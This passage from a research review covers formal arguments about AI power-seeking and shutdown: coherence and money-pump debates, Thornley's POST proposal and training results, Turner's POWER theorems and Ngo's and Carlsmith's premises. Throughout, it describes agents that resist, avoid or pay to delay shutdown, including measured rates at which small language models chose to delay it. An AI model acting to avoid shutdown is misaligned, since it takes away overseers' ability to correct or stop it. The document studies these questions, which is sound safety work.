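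Bales challenges the claim about guaranteed losses with the example of an agent that violates Continuity. The agent prefers A to B and B to C, but will not accept any risk of C, however small, to get A instead of B. It will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of C, and the same penny to remove a risk of one in a billion. That may be foolish, but the agent gets a lower risk of C for its penny, so the trade is not a guaranteed loss.

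Bostrom had already noted that incoherence does little harm when nobody is around to exploit it. Bales adds that an exploiter would need to know the agent's preferences and have the right goods to offer, and would usually have easier ways to exploit the agent. Fraudsters who lie and skilled investors who know more than their trading partners can take advantage of an agent even if its preferences satisfy every axiom. Successful institutions can have incoherent preferences too. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, then a board of these three that votes by majority has cyclic preferences. Companies in fiercely competitive markets still use majority votes.

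Coherence is also hard to achieve. Exact maximisation over a detailed picture of the world is beyond any feasible computer, and the effort that engineers spend on making an AI's preferences coherent could instead go into something else, such as improving its understanding of finance. Bales also finds a difficulty for agents that improve themselves. If an AI with cyclic preferences over A, B and C designs a successor without the cycle, the successor must lack one of the original preferences. If the successor prefers A to C where its designer preferred C to A, it will spend resources on swaps that the designer regards as harmful. An incoherent agent may therefore have reason, by its current preferences, not to build a coherent successor.

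Bales allows that expected utility may still be a useful model. He thinks exploitation could push AI towards approximate coherence, mainly in situations it meets often and where somebody is likely to exploit it. An AI that trades with people every day might become very hard to money-pump but remain inconsistent about matters that never come up. Even then, predicting its behaviour would require knowing what its utility function is like.

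### Thornley on the missing theorems

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023) observed that writers on AI safety had for about fifteen years cited theorems as showing that an agent must either act as an expected-utility maximiser or be liable to follow dominated strategies. He checked the theorems and found that none shows this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems do not involve dominated strategies. The "Dutch book" results concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. Wald's complete class theorem comes closest because it links undominated policies to expected utility, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

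Shah objected in the comments that theorems always rest on assumptions and that a summary in English cannot list them all. He also offered a small coherence theorem. Suppose an agent can name the price it would pay to move from any situation to any other. If it would pay to move from the first situation to the second, and from the second to the third, then it must demand payment to move from the third back to the first. Otherwise a trader could profit by leading it around the cycle. Thornley agreed that this was a theorem. However, it rules out cycles without showing that the agent maximises utility. As Shah noted, it also assumes complete preferences, since the agent can put a price on every move.

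By the end they agreed on nearly all the mathematics but disagreed about whether earlier authors had made a serious mistake. Shah thought that the case for AI risk needs a separate argument that AI will be goal-directed, and that plausible arguments for this exist. Thornley agreed.

Whether Thornley's title is true depends partly on definitions, but his point about Completeness matters whatever the theorems are called. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book gives money-pump arguments for the axioms, and its arguments for the other three axioms assume Completeness. If capable agents can have incomplete preferences without losing by it, much of the case for expected utility fails too.

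### Turning down A, then being offered less than A

An agent can lack a preference between two options because it is indifferent or because it cannot rank them. Making one option slightly better distinguishes the two cases. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose the one that gets an extra dollar. But a person who cannot rank a Fabergé egg against a lost wedding album may still be unable to rank them when the egg comes with an extra dollar. Thornley calls this second case a preferential gap, and an agent with complete preferences has no such gaps.

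An agent with gaps in its preferences appears to be exploitable. Suppose it prefers the egg to the egg minus 1 dollar, but ranks the album neither above nor below either of them. It starts with the egg, swaps it for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg minus 1 dollar. Its preferences allow both swaps, but it ends up with the egg it started with and 1 dollar less.

The preferences permit these trades but don't require them, so the agent can also follow a rule about its past choices. Thornley's rule is that the agent never chooses an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. The agent turned down A in the first swap, so when someone offers A−, which it ranks below A, it refuses and keeps the album. It has lost nothing, since it never ranked the album below the egg.

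The rule never forces an agent that foresees its later choices to act against its own preferences. Suppose the agent passes up A and must then choose between B and C. The rule would cause trouble only if it excluded B for being worse than A and left only C, which the agent likes even less than B. But then C is also worse than A, so the agent would have foreseen that both later options were worse and taken A at the start. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming and that it can reason backwards from them. Without that knowledge or foresight, the agent may lose money, but Thornley would blame its ignorance rather than its preferences.

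The rule works only if the agent remembers past offers or follows a plan that serves the same purpose. An agent that starts each task with no memory of earlier ones could fall for the second trade.

### Pressure to fill the gaps

John Wentworth and David Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) argues that agents with gaps in their preferences have a reason to fill those gaps. It treats such an agent as a committee in which any member can veto a trade. Suppose one member ranks anchovy pizza first, pepperoni second and mushroom last, and the other ranks pepperoni first, mushroom second and anchovy last. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so the committee does too, but it cannot rank anchovy against either.

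The committee has a mushroom pizza. It can trade mushroom for anchovy now, and anchovy for pepperoni later. One member vetoes the first trade and the other would veto the second, so they stay with mushroom although both would rather have pepperoni. They would do better to agree in advance to accept both trades. The committee would then act as though it ranked pepperoni above anchovy, which would close one of the gaps in its preferences. Wentworth and Lorell's contracts can also use chance, so that each member expects to gain even though a particular trade might leave that member worse off.

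This differs from a money pump because the agent misses a gain rather than taking a loss. The argument is strong for agents that are committees with vetoes, but incomplete preferences can have other structures. An agent with the same gaps in its preferences but no vetoes can foresee both trades and plan to end up with pepperoni, without settling how it ranks anchovy in general. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen proved theorems to show that agents with incomplete preferences need not follow dominated strategies, contrary to what he took Wentworth and Lorell to claim.

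Petersen's results make it hard to say that competence forces an agent to complete its preferences, but they do not show that gaps in those preferences will persist in practice. Training might fill them, or an agent might find it simpler to settle on a complete ranking than to keep track of every option it has turned down.

### Using gaps to allow shutdown

Thornley wants the gaps to persist because he thinks they could make AI safer. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proved a theorem about why this is difficult, and David Thorstad sets it out and criticises it in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). In the theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. An agent that prefers what it expects from staying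 on will reliably try to prevent the press, and one that prefers what it expects after shutdown will reliably try to cause it. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent does not mind tampering with the button in itself.

An agent with complete preferences leaves the button alone only if the two prospects are exactly tied, and the slightest improvement to either breaks the tie. A preferential gap can persist after such an improvement. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Thornley therefore proposed training agents to have preferences between trajectories of the same length and preferential gaps between trajectories of different lengths, where a trajectory is a whole run of events up to shutdown. Thornley calls this condition POST, for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories".

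Together with some further conditions, POST implies what Thornley calls Neutrality: roughly, the agent never pays a cost to make one trajectory length more likely than another. Say that an agent will achieve 10 units of its goal if someone shuts it down early and 40 if nobody does, and that the chances are even. By spending 1 unit it can raise its chance of running on to 90%. A maximiser compares

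no interference: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 25

interference: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 39 = 36

and interferes. A neutral agent compares 10 with 9 in case of an early shutdown, and 40 with 39 in case of a late one. Interference is worse both times, so the agent leaves the button alone.

#### The training experiments

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, designed a reward for training agents in this way and tested it on very simple ones. The agents collect coins on a grid until the game shuts them down, and they can delay shutdown by stepping on a button. An agent with no preference about how long the run lasts should press the button about half the time and, whichever length it chooses, collect the most valuable coins available in a run of that length.

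To produce this behaviour, the reward shrinks when an agent keeps choosing the same length. The agent plays the same grid many times. In round i its reward is

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where c is the value of the coins it collects, m is the most it could have collected in a run of that length, k is the number of lengths available, n is how often it has already chosen this length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Take λ = 0.9 and two available lengths, and suppose the agent chose the short run in both of the first two rounds. In the third round, a perfect short run earns 0.9 and a perfect long run about 1.11. Over many rounds, the agent does best by mixing the two evenly.

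*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to neural networks. The researchers trained agents on grids with two standard algorithms and tested them on new grids. Measured against the best possible run of the chosen length, the agents collected 11% more than agents with an ordinary reward under one algorithm and 18% more under the other. This surprised the researchers, who suspect that the element of chance kept the agents from memorising their training grids.

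They also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 multiple-choice questions about short and long runs. After this training both models split their choices almost evenly between the best short run and the best long one. A harder test then offered them something they had not seen in training, a chance to pay for a later shutdown. As in the example with 25 and 36 units, paying always raised the expected score but lowered the score for every particular length. The June 2026 version of *Towards shutdownable agents* gives these results:

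| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of choosing a long run | 0.995 | 0.487 | 0.789 | 0.502 |
| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of questions on which paying was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

How good the result looks depends on how a model picks its actions. If it always took its most likely option, it would almost never accept a loss to delay shutdown. If it sampled from its probabilities, as language models often do, Qwen would still accept one 30% of the time. Llama also learned a cruder rule than intended and became less likely to delay shutdown even when delay improved the score for every length. Both models are small by the standards of 2026, and they were picking options on a questionnaire, with no real shutdown at stake. The experiments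 show that the training signal works and carries over to somewhat different questions. It is unknown whether the effect would hold in an agent with a long task and real means of resisting shutdown.

#### Doubts about the proposal

Thorstad's main complaint is that an agent can usually do more good by running longer, and a neutral agent ignores this. Suppose an agent can choose between a short run that collects 1 coin and a long run that collects 100. An ordinary agent always chooses the long run, while a neutral agent chooses it half the time and averages 50.5 coins. The neutral agent still gets full marks for usefulness because, as Cullen and colleagues acknowledge, they score each run against the best run of the same length. A score based on total coins would reward agents for preferring longer runs, which is the preference they want to remove. Thornley argues that neutral agents can also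 be useful in the everyday sense, but Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested this.

A sceptic of Thorstad's complaint might fairly reply that how much worse an agent does its job under Neutrality probably depends on who controls the length of the run. When operators decide when to stop the agent, it can do its job well and not interfere with their decision. The loss is greater when the agent has to act to keep running. For example, an agent that has to pay to renew its own hosting contract before it can finish a job might let the contract lapse.

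Thorstad also doubts that POST achieves much in return for this drawback. Thornley's theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. A request would give the agent new information, because people who urgently want a system to stop probably know of some harm it is about to do, and an agent that cares about their wishes will take this into account. Thorstad compares such an agent to his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. Thornley, however, intends POST as a failsafe for agents that have ended up with bad goals and may not care what people want. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines the two ideas. It models an AI that tries to satisfy human preferences and can defer to a shutdown instruction, block it or cause it, and argues that safety requires incomplete preferences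 as well as uncertainty.

A failsafe is useful only if it is easier to get right than the agent's goals. Thornley thinks POST meets this requirement because trainers can easily observe how long a run lasted and the condition is simple enough to generalise well. Cullen and colleagues list this as a hypothesis they still need to test.

Wentworth remained unconvinced for a different reason. In *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, he describes the target as an agent that pursues one goal until the shutdown button is pressed and another afterwards. An agent with gaps in its preferences might instead settle on a plan at the outset and then act as though its preferences were complete, which could include making sure that nobody presses the button. Neutrality is meant to rule out such plans when they require the agent to give something up, but it offers less protection when the agent can interfere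 without giving anything up.

POST does not stop a neutral agent from building another agent that resists shutdown. In discussion of the June version, the reply was that exact copies would also be neutral, and that a neutral agent would not give anything up to hide what it was building, so people would probably notice.

POST also does not remove the other convergent instrumental incentives. If the company's budget agent satisfied POST, it would spend nothing to prevent its shutdown, but it would still have reason to accept wider access if that helped it cut costs in both short and long runs.

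## Theorems on optimal and trained agents, 2019–2023

Bostrom argued that survival and resources help with a wide range of goals, but he did not try to count those goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) did so, proving that in many simple environments, most of the goals an agent might have give it a reason to keep its options open and avoid shutdown. Their proof needed only the layout of the environment, whereas Benson-Tilsen and Soares had built a stock of resources into their model. Two later papers extended the result to agents that choose imperfectly and to agents that pick up their goals in training.

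### Markov decision processes

The theorems concern Markov decision processes, a standard model of step-by-step choice. Such a process has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and the agent's action. The agent can always see which state it is in. In the video game Pac-Man, a state is what the screen shows and the actions are the joystick moves.

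A reward function gives each state a number, and a policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state. The discount rate, written γ, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its size and one two steps away for 0.81. A reward of 1 at every step then adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, or 1/(1 − γ) in general. As γ approaches 1, later rewards count almost as much as immediate ones, so the state where the agent ends up matters far more than the states it passes through. An optimal policy earns the highest expected discounted total, which is called the optimal value of the starting state.

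A small process can model the budget agent in the week when the administrator plans to switch it off. From the starting state, the agent can let the shutdown happen, which leads to "off", or prevent it, which leads to "awake". From "awake" it can move to "cheap", where it keeps spending low, "busy", where it runs every server, or "idle", where it does nothing. The agent stays in whichever of the four end states it reaches, and that state's reward counts at every later step, even if the agent is off.

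Turner and colleagues keep the environment fixed and ask what optimal policies have in common across different reward functions, whereas the company would have one particular reward function in mind.

### The POWER formula

Their measure of power, which they write in capitals to separate it from the everyday idea, is

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over R of [V*(R, s, γ) − R(s)]

where s is the state in question and the other parts are as follows:

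- R is a reward function drawn from some chosen distribution. A common choice gives every state an independent random reward between 0 and 1.
- V*(R, s, γ) is the optimal value, the most that an agent starting in s can expect to earn if R is its reward function.
- R(s) is the reward for being in s at the outset. The formula subtracts it because the agent has no control over it.
- (1 − γ)/γ puts the result on a fixed scale. The later rewards carry the weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by the inverse turns the total into an average reward per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

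With γ = 0.9 and a reward function that gives "awake" 0.5, "cheap" 0.9, "busy" 0.4 and "idle" 0.2, an optimal agent in "awake" goes to "cheap" and stays there. The weights on later rewards add up to 9, so the optimal value is 0.5 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.6. Subtracting 0.5 and dividing by 9 gives 0.9, the reward of the best reachable end state. The POWER of "awake" is the average of this figure over all the random reward functions. It equals 3/4, because the largest of three random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 3/4. Only one future is possible from "off", so its POWER is 1/2.

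An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. The comparison depends on the agent's patience. Turner's blog post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* illustrates this with a deal between two roommates, in which one chooses today's ice cream shop and the other chooses where they will live next year. Someone who cares only about today would say the first roommate gains POWER, while someone who cares about next year would say the second does.

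The formula uses optimal policies, so its result doesn't depend on what the agent knows. One policy open to a person is to buy the winning lottery ticket, so under the formula they have the power to win even without knowing which ticket that is. Turner and colleagues offer a variant that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows about. Under this variant, an agent can gain power by learning as well as by moving to a better position.

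### More options and the symmetry argument

The first main result is that states with more options have more POWER for most distributions of reward functions. The second is that an action that keeps more options open is optimal for most reward functions.

Every policy produces a pattern of future visits to states. In the strict sense used here, one state offers at least as many options as another if swapping the labels of some states turns every useful pattern available from the second into a pattern available from the first. Few environments meet this condition when it has to hold step by step, for every discount rate. It is much easier to meet for an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward (γ = 1), because only the states it ends up in, or keeps cycling through, matter. The budget agent has one long-run pattern from "off", which is staying off, and three from "awake", and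 swapping labels turns "staying off" into any of those three.

The proof pairs each reward function that favours the smaller set of options with one that favours the larger set. If the highest reward is in the smaller set, swapping the rewards according to the change of labels moves it into the larger set and puts a lower reward in its place. The agent then prefers the larger set, and any additional options there can only make it more attractive. Repeating the swap restores the original reward function, so no two reward functions have the same partner. Reward functions that favour the smaller set therefore cannot outnumber those that favour the larger one.

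Suppose the budget agent's four end states have rewards 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order, and the agent is patient enough that only these rewards matter. In the first row below, shutdown ("off") has the highest reward. Each later row swaps the reward for "off" with that of another end state.

| | Off | Cheap | Busy | Idle | Best end state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assignment | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Off |
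| Swap "off" and "cheap" | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Cheap |
| Swap "off" and "busy" | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | Busy |
| Swap "off" and "idle" | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | Idle |

There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to shutdown and its three alternatives. Shutdown is optimal when it has the reward of 4, which happens in 6 of these assignments, because the other three rewards can go in any order. Swapping shutdown's reward with that of each alternative turns each of these 6 assignments into three others in which avoiding shutdown is optimal. An optimal agent therefore avoids shutdown under 18 of the 24 assignments, or three quarters. With 999 alternatives, the share would be 999 in 1,000.

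Turner and colleagues proved that at least as many assignments favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. They conjectured that the ratio grows with the number of alternatives, as it does here, and two of them proved this in 2022.

The main application is to shutdown, which can be modeled as a terminal state, meaning one the agent cannot leave. Most reward functions do not make any given terminal state the best outcome. In Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost stays at the "game over" screen, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid the ghost, even though most of them do not resemble the game's actual scoring.

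### What "most reward functions" means

The claim that most reward functions favour keeping options open uses "most" in a narrow sense. Turner and colleagues define a reward function's orbit as all the functions made by rearranging its rewards among the states. "Most" means that in every orbit, leaving out ties, at least as many functions favour the action that keeps options open as favour the alternative.

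This result is based on counting versions of the reward function, with each given the same weight. It does not give the probability that a developer will specify a particular version or that training will produce it. Turner and colleagues make this point in a footnote and add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They respond that it may still be hard to find versions that create no harmful incentive.

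The counts also depend on how the modeller divides the world into states. Suppose the model of the budget agent had one state for "still running" and three for being off, depending on whether it left its records complete, partial or missing. The same theorem would then show that most assignments favour shutdown. The usual conclusion holds only if survival leads to more outcomes that differ in ways the agent cares about than shutdown does. That assumption seems reasonable for an agent with wide-ranging goals about the world, but less so for one that cares only whether a report was on time.

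The optimal action also does not always lead to more POWER. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where one route leads to a junction with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a junction with a POWER of 2/3. For two thirds of random reward functions, the second route is optimal. The first junction gives access to one more end state, but it is a detour for an agent that wants either of the others. In the blog post, Turner uses air travel to show how much such results depend on what an agent can already do. Driving to the airport helps someone reach almost any random point on Earth, but not if their private jet can take off from their home.

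Turner and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the 2019 paper. Real tasks seldom let the agent see the full state, and trained policies are rarely optimal. POWER measures only the agent's own position, and the paper gives no formal account of when seeking POWER takes power from others. They conjecture, but do not prove, that patient optimal agents will tend to gather resources to the detriment of others. They also caution that the results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

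### Agents that choose badly

The swapping argument requires only that changing the agent's goal changes its choice, not that the agent picks the best option. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) built a more general theorem on this observation in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*.

The theorem applies to any decision rule that takes a parameter, such as a utility function, and gives the probability of choosing each outcome. Let A be a set of outcomes the agent can reach without gaining power, and B a set it can reach only with power. The rule is retargetable from A to B in n ways if, for every parameter that makes it favour A, there are n rearrangements of that parameter that each make it favour B. The rearranged parameters must be among those under consideration, and no two may coincide. If the rule meets these conditions, then in every orbit (a set of parameters that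 are rearrangements of one another), the parameters favouring B outnumber those favouring A by at least n to 1.

They illustrate this with a simplified Pac-Man in which the only outcomes are death, a cherry and an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. The table shows how many of these assignments make survival more likely than death under each rule.

| Decision rule | How it chooses | Survival likelier | Death likelier | Tie |
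|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | Highest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Minimiser | Lowest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Boltzmann chooser | At random, with better outcomes exponentially likelier | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Satisficer with threshold 3 | At random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Random chooser | Every outcome equally likely | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Stubborn chooser | Always death | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The stubborn chooser is the only one the theorem does not cover, because changing the utilities does not change what it chooses. The theorem also covers an agent that samples a few options at random and takes the best, and a "quantilizer", which chooses at random from, say, the top tenth of all options. More generally, it covers any rule whose choices depend only on the options' expected utilities, provided B contains enough copies of A.

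The satisficer's row shows how weak the conclusion can be. If death is worth 0, the satisficer never picks it. If death is worth 5 or 10, death and one of the fruits both pass the threshold, so the agent dies half the time. The formal condition still holds, since 2 is at least twice 0. In the earlier 100-paperclip example, a satisficer could take the backup resources or leave them. This is consistent with the theorem, which counts over many possible goals and does not predict what an agent will do with a particular one.

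Averaged over the six assignments, an agent following any rule in the table except the stubborn one survives two thirds of the time. A rule that looks only at utilities has no bias towards any particular outcome, so the average reflects only that two of the three outcomes require survival. The theorem therefore does not show that maximising adds to the tendency. Maximising does change how reliably the agent acts on a given goal. When its utilities favour a fruit, the maximiser always survives, while the satisficer may not.

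Choosing an outcome at random is also different from acting at random. As Turner and Tadepalli point out, someone who turns a steering wheel at random is not driving to a random destination. Even the random chooser in the table has to be competent enough to reach the outcome it picks.

### Competence and the object of the goal

Competence also affects whether training can redirect an agent. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an explorer collects treasure. Suppose the reward depends on which items the explorer holds at the end. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, does not learn to leave the first room whatever the items are worth, so swapping their values cannot redirect it. A better algorithm that can explore three more rooms will stay for the key in the first room if keys are worth more than swords, but will leave to fetch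 a sword if the two values are swapped.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate from such cases that more capable training methods are generally more retargetable. They use the same idea to explain why the agents of 2022 were harmless. Those agents could not learn the long sequences of actions needed to resist shutdown, even though many of their possible goals would have given them a reason to.

The prediction can reverse depending on what the goal is about. Suppose the explorer will die unless it climbs down the ladder at the start. Most goals that assign a value to the first action itself lead to death, because only one of the five available actions is safe. But most goals about the screen it will see a thousand steps later require it to climb down and survive. Shah's twitching robot, which values a particular sequence of movements, resembles an agent with the first kind of goal. Turner and Tadepalli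 consider such agents less worrying, but also less useful, when their goals concern only actions.

### Goals compatible with training

Neither theorem explains why a trained agent's goal should resemble a random draw from an orbit. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to account for training. They assume that training gives the agent a goal, represented as a reward function that may differ from the one its trainers used. They define the training-compatible goal set as the set of all reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

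In CoinRun, a simple platform game, an agent was trained with rewards for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. Its behaviour in training was consistent with wanting either the coin or the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end. This is called goal misgeneralisation, and it happens because training does not determine how much the agent values situations it has never met.

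Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new state where one action leads to a shutdown state, also new to it, and the others keep it running. Rewards in states the agent never visited did not affect its behaviour in training, so they can be rearranged without leaving the compatible set. The swapping argument therefore applies again, except that the reward for shutdown counts only once here, whereas in the 2019 paper it counts at every later step. The agent can still return to some of the other states repeatedly.

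For example, take γ = 0.9 and a state where the agent could stay forever, so that its discounted number of visits is 10. Suppose the shutdown state has a reward of 5 and the other state a reward of 0.3. The comparison, measured from the next step, is

shutdown: 1 × 5 = 5

staying on: 10 × 0.3 = 3

and the agent shuts down. After a swap of the two rewards, shutdown is worth 0.3 and staying on is worth 50. If there are n states of this kind, every compatible goal that favours shutdown has at least n counterparts that favour staying on. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown, leaving out any ties. With 9 such states the share is 90%. A more patient agent expects more discounted visits to each state, so more states qualify and the share rises.

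Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions behind this result and call for work to relax them:

- The agent learns a goal in training.
- Training picks that goal at random from the compatible set, with every goal equally likely.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite, and no reward is negative.
- The agent is patient.
- From the new state, the agent cannot reach any state that it met in training.

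The result depends on the assumption about negative rewards. If every reward were negative, a sufficiently patient agent would rather be shut down and receive a negative reward once than run forever and keep receiving them.

The last assumption would often fail for an office agent. If the budget agent avoided its shutdown, it would return to the servers and invoices it had practised on, and its training would limit how much it could value being there. Developers could also shut the agent down regularly during training, which would make the shutdown state familiar and let them reward the agent for accepting it. The theorem does not cover either case. It fits best when the agent faces shutdown for the first time and in unfamiliar surroundings, which may be when developers most need it to accept shutdown.

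The most doubtful assumption is that training is equally likely to produce each compatible goal, with no extra weight for simple or natural ones. For a model trained on thousands of tasks in which it followed instructions, "do what the administrator asks" might be easier to learn than a goal that happens to give the same results in training. If training favours some goals, the share could be much higher or lower than n/(n + 1).

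### Which structures can developers retarget?

A separable goal, such as the explicit maximiser's stored budget target, makes an agent retargetable most directly. But the parameter someone changes to retarget it can also lie outside the finished agent. Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the resulting policy. If a company trained the same network with a different scoring rule and got a different set of habits, the process would be retargetable even if neither the original agent nor the new one contained a replaceable goal. An agent that takes on whatever task a user types is retargetable through its instructions, whatever its internal structure.

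A messy agent can therefore still fall under these theorems. Krakovna and Kramar assume a learned goal, so their result applies less to an agent made only of habits. Turner and Tadepalli require only a sufficiently flexible process, and customers want general AI systems largely for their flexibility.

The argument could fail if an agent's choice about shutdown, like the stubborn chooser's choice, is not retargetable. Suppose the tangle of habits includes deferring to administrators, and this habit survives whatever changes the developers make to tasks and rewards. Rearranging the rewards would then change how the agent spends its time but not whether it accepts a shutdown. The same could be true of a clean agent if its planner discarded every plan that interfered with an administrator before comparing the rest. Thornley's neutral agents avoid the result in another way. If such an agent is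 equally likely to choose a short run or a long one whatever the rewards, every assignment of rewards gives a tie between the two.

A developer can thus look for the choices that stay the same when an agent's goal changes. An agent may be easy to redirect between office tasks but impossible to redirect towards resisting its operators. The theorems do not show how to train such an agent, or how to check that it still won't resist them in new situations.

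### Turner's reservations

In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner concluded from this work that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. But in May 2023 he added a note to the top of the post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment".

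His main reason is that reward in actual training only reinforces behaviour, and the resulting agent need not care about reward at all. The 2019 paper instead treats the reward function as the agent's goal and analyses the optimal policy for it. Turner and Tadepalli had already warned about this difference in a footnote. Turner went further in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), where he wrote that he had misdirected thousands of hours into power-seeking theorems because he mistakenly saw reinforcement learning as a way to build reward-maximisers. He also described the counting arguments in two of his own papers as irrelevant.

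Turner's essay takes its case against counting from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. Real neural networks can learn to add four-digit numbers from a limited set of examples, even though only a tiny fraction of the functions that fit those examples also get most other sums right. Counting functions would therefore wrongly predict that the networks will fail on new sums. The essay targets a counting argument for scheming, but the example is directly relevant to Krakovna and Kramar's second assumption, because their compatible set also includes everything that fits the training, with no constraint elsewhere.

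The theorems still hold despite this objection. If an agent plans far ahead for a goal about the state of the world, and nobody has shaped that goal with shutdown in mind, they give a reason not to expect it to accept shutdown by chance. They do not establish how likely training is to produce such an agent. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) denies that they support predictions of catastrophic power-seeking.

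In his essay, Turner argues only against the idea that scaling up language models, with light reinforcement learning afterwards, will produce schemers. He sets aside systems that developers deliberately train to be agentic and autonomous. A commenter asked about training a powerful model for a very long time on tasks that reward outcomes, until it learned to pursue those outcomes in all sorts of circumstances. Turner replied that this could be a very bad idea, because training for agency might well produce it, and that agency might be broad in scope. He did not think disaster would follow by default, but he considered such training more dangerous than pretraining a language model.

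## The premises that lead from agency to power-seeking, 2020–2025

Turner's warning about training for agency doesn't specify which features of an agent would make it dangerous. Ngo and Carlsmith each tried to list these features so that people could separately dispute each premise of the argument that AI agents would seek power.

### Ngo's six traits

Ngo argued in *AGI safety from first principles* that instrumental convergence leads to dangerous behaviour only in agents that have final goals large enough in scale to benefit from power and that pursue instrumental goals even when this leads to extreme outcomes. Like Shah, he thought that utility functions fit too many kinds of behaviour to be informative, so he tried to describe how such an agent thinks. He also doubted the popular definition of an optimiser as something that searches for options that score well on an "explicitly represented"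 objective, since it is hard to say what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly.

These are his six traits in more detail:

- Self-awareness. The agent understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. A very advanced model of physics might have a detailed picture of the world that leaves out the model itself.
- Planning. The agent considers many possible sequences of actions, including long ones. A question-answering system might only consider ways of splitting a question into smaller questions.
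- Consequentialism. It chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes. People do this only partly, since they also follow rules.
- Scale. Its choices take account of effects that are far away or a long time off.
- Coherence. It is united behind the plan it judges best. People lack this when their impulses conflict with their considered aims, and a group of AI systems would lack it if the members wanted different things.
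- Flexibility. It changes its plan when circumstances change. One member of a group might be able to carry out a plan that the others helped to devise, but not to rethink it.

Coherence here requires less than the consistent preferences discussed in the money-pump debate. An agent with cyclic preferences about fruit could still coordinate its efforts around a plan to take over a company.

The scale of an agent's goals matters most for the link to power. An agent that cares only about keeping one server cool for the next hour has little use for money or political influence, however well it plans. But Ngo notes that humans came to dominate the planet without anyone planning over centuries, because many individuals each made a slightly better tool or explored slightly further. Agents with modest goals could similarly gain a great deal of influence together without any of them aiming for it.

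Training an agent on small-scale tasks does not guarantee that its goals will be small-scale. Ngo thinks that an agent represents its goals using the concepts it has, and that these concepts generalize to new situations. An agent that was always rewarded for gathering resources in a simulation might learn the goal of amassing as many resources as possible, which has no upper limit. Developers will also want some goals to extend beyond the training tasks, because an AI that runs a company has to care about results years away.

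Ngo doubts that these traits come automatically with intelligence. The human visual system does useful processing without being especially goal-directed, and a language model might likewise learn to answer questions no human can answer while having none of the six traits. But training in complex, competitive environments rewards agents that plan further ahead than their rivals. Even an agent with all six traits might never seek power if its goal were to remain subordinate to humans.

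### Carlsmith's three properties

The argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* concerns systems with three properties. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring power today, such as hacking, scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means being able to work out, about as well as people can, what would happen if the system had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off, and using this knowledge when planning.

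Carlsmith drops many of the assumptions that earlier arguments made. He requires only that treating the system as a planner predicts its behaviour well enough. The system need not maximise expected utility, store an explicit objective or plan all the time. Its goals may be complicated, short-term or different from one situation to the next, and it can consist of many parts that do not plan individually. Someone can therefore accept all of Thornley and Bales's objections to the coherence arguments and still accept Carlsmith's argument.

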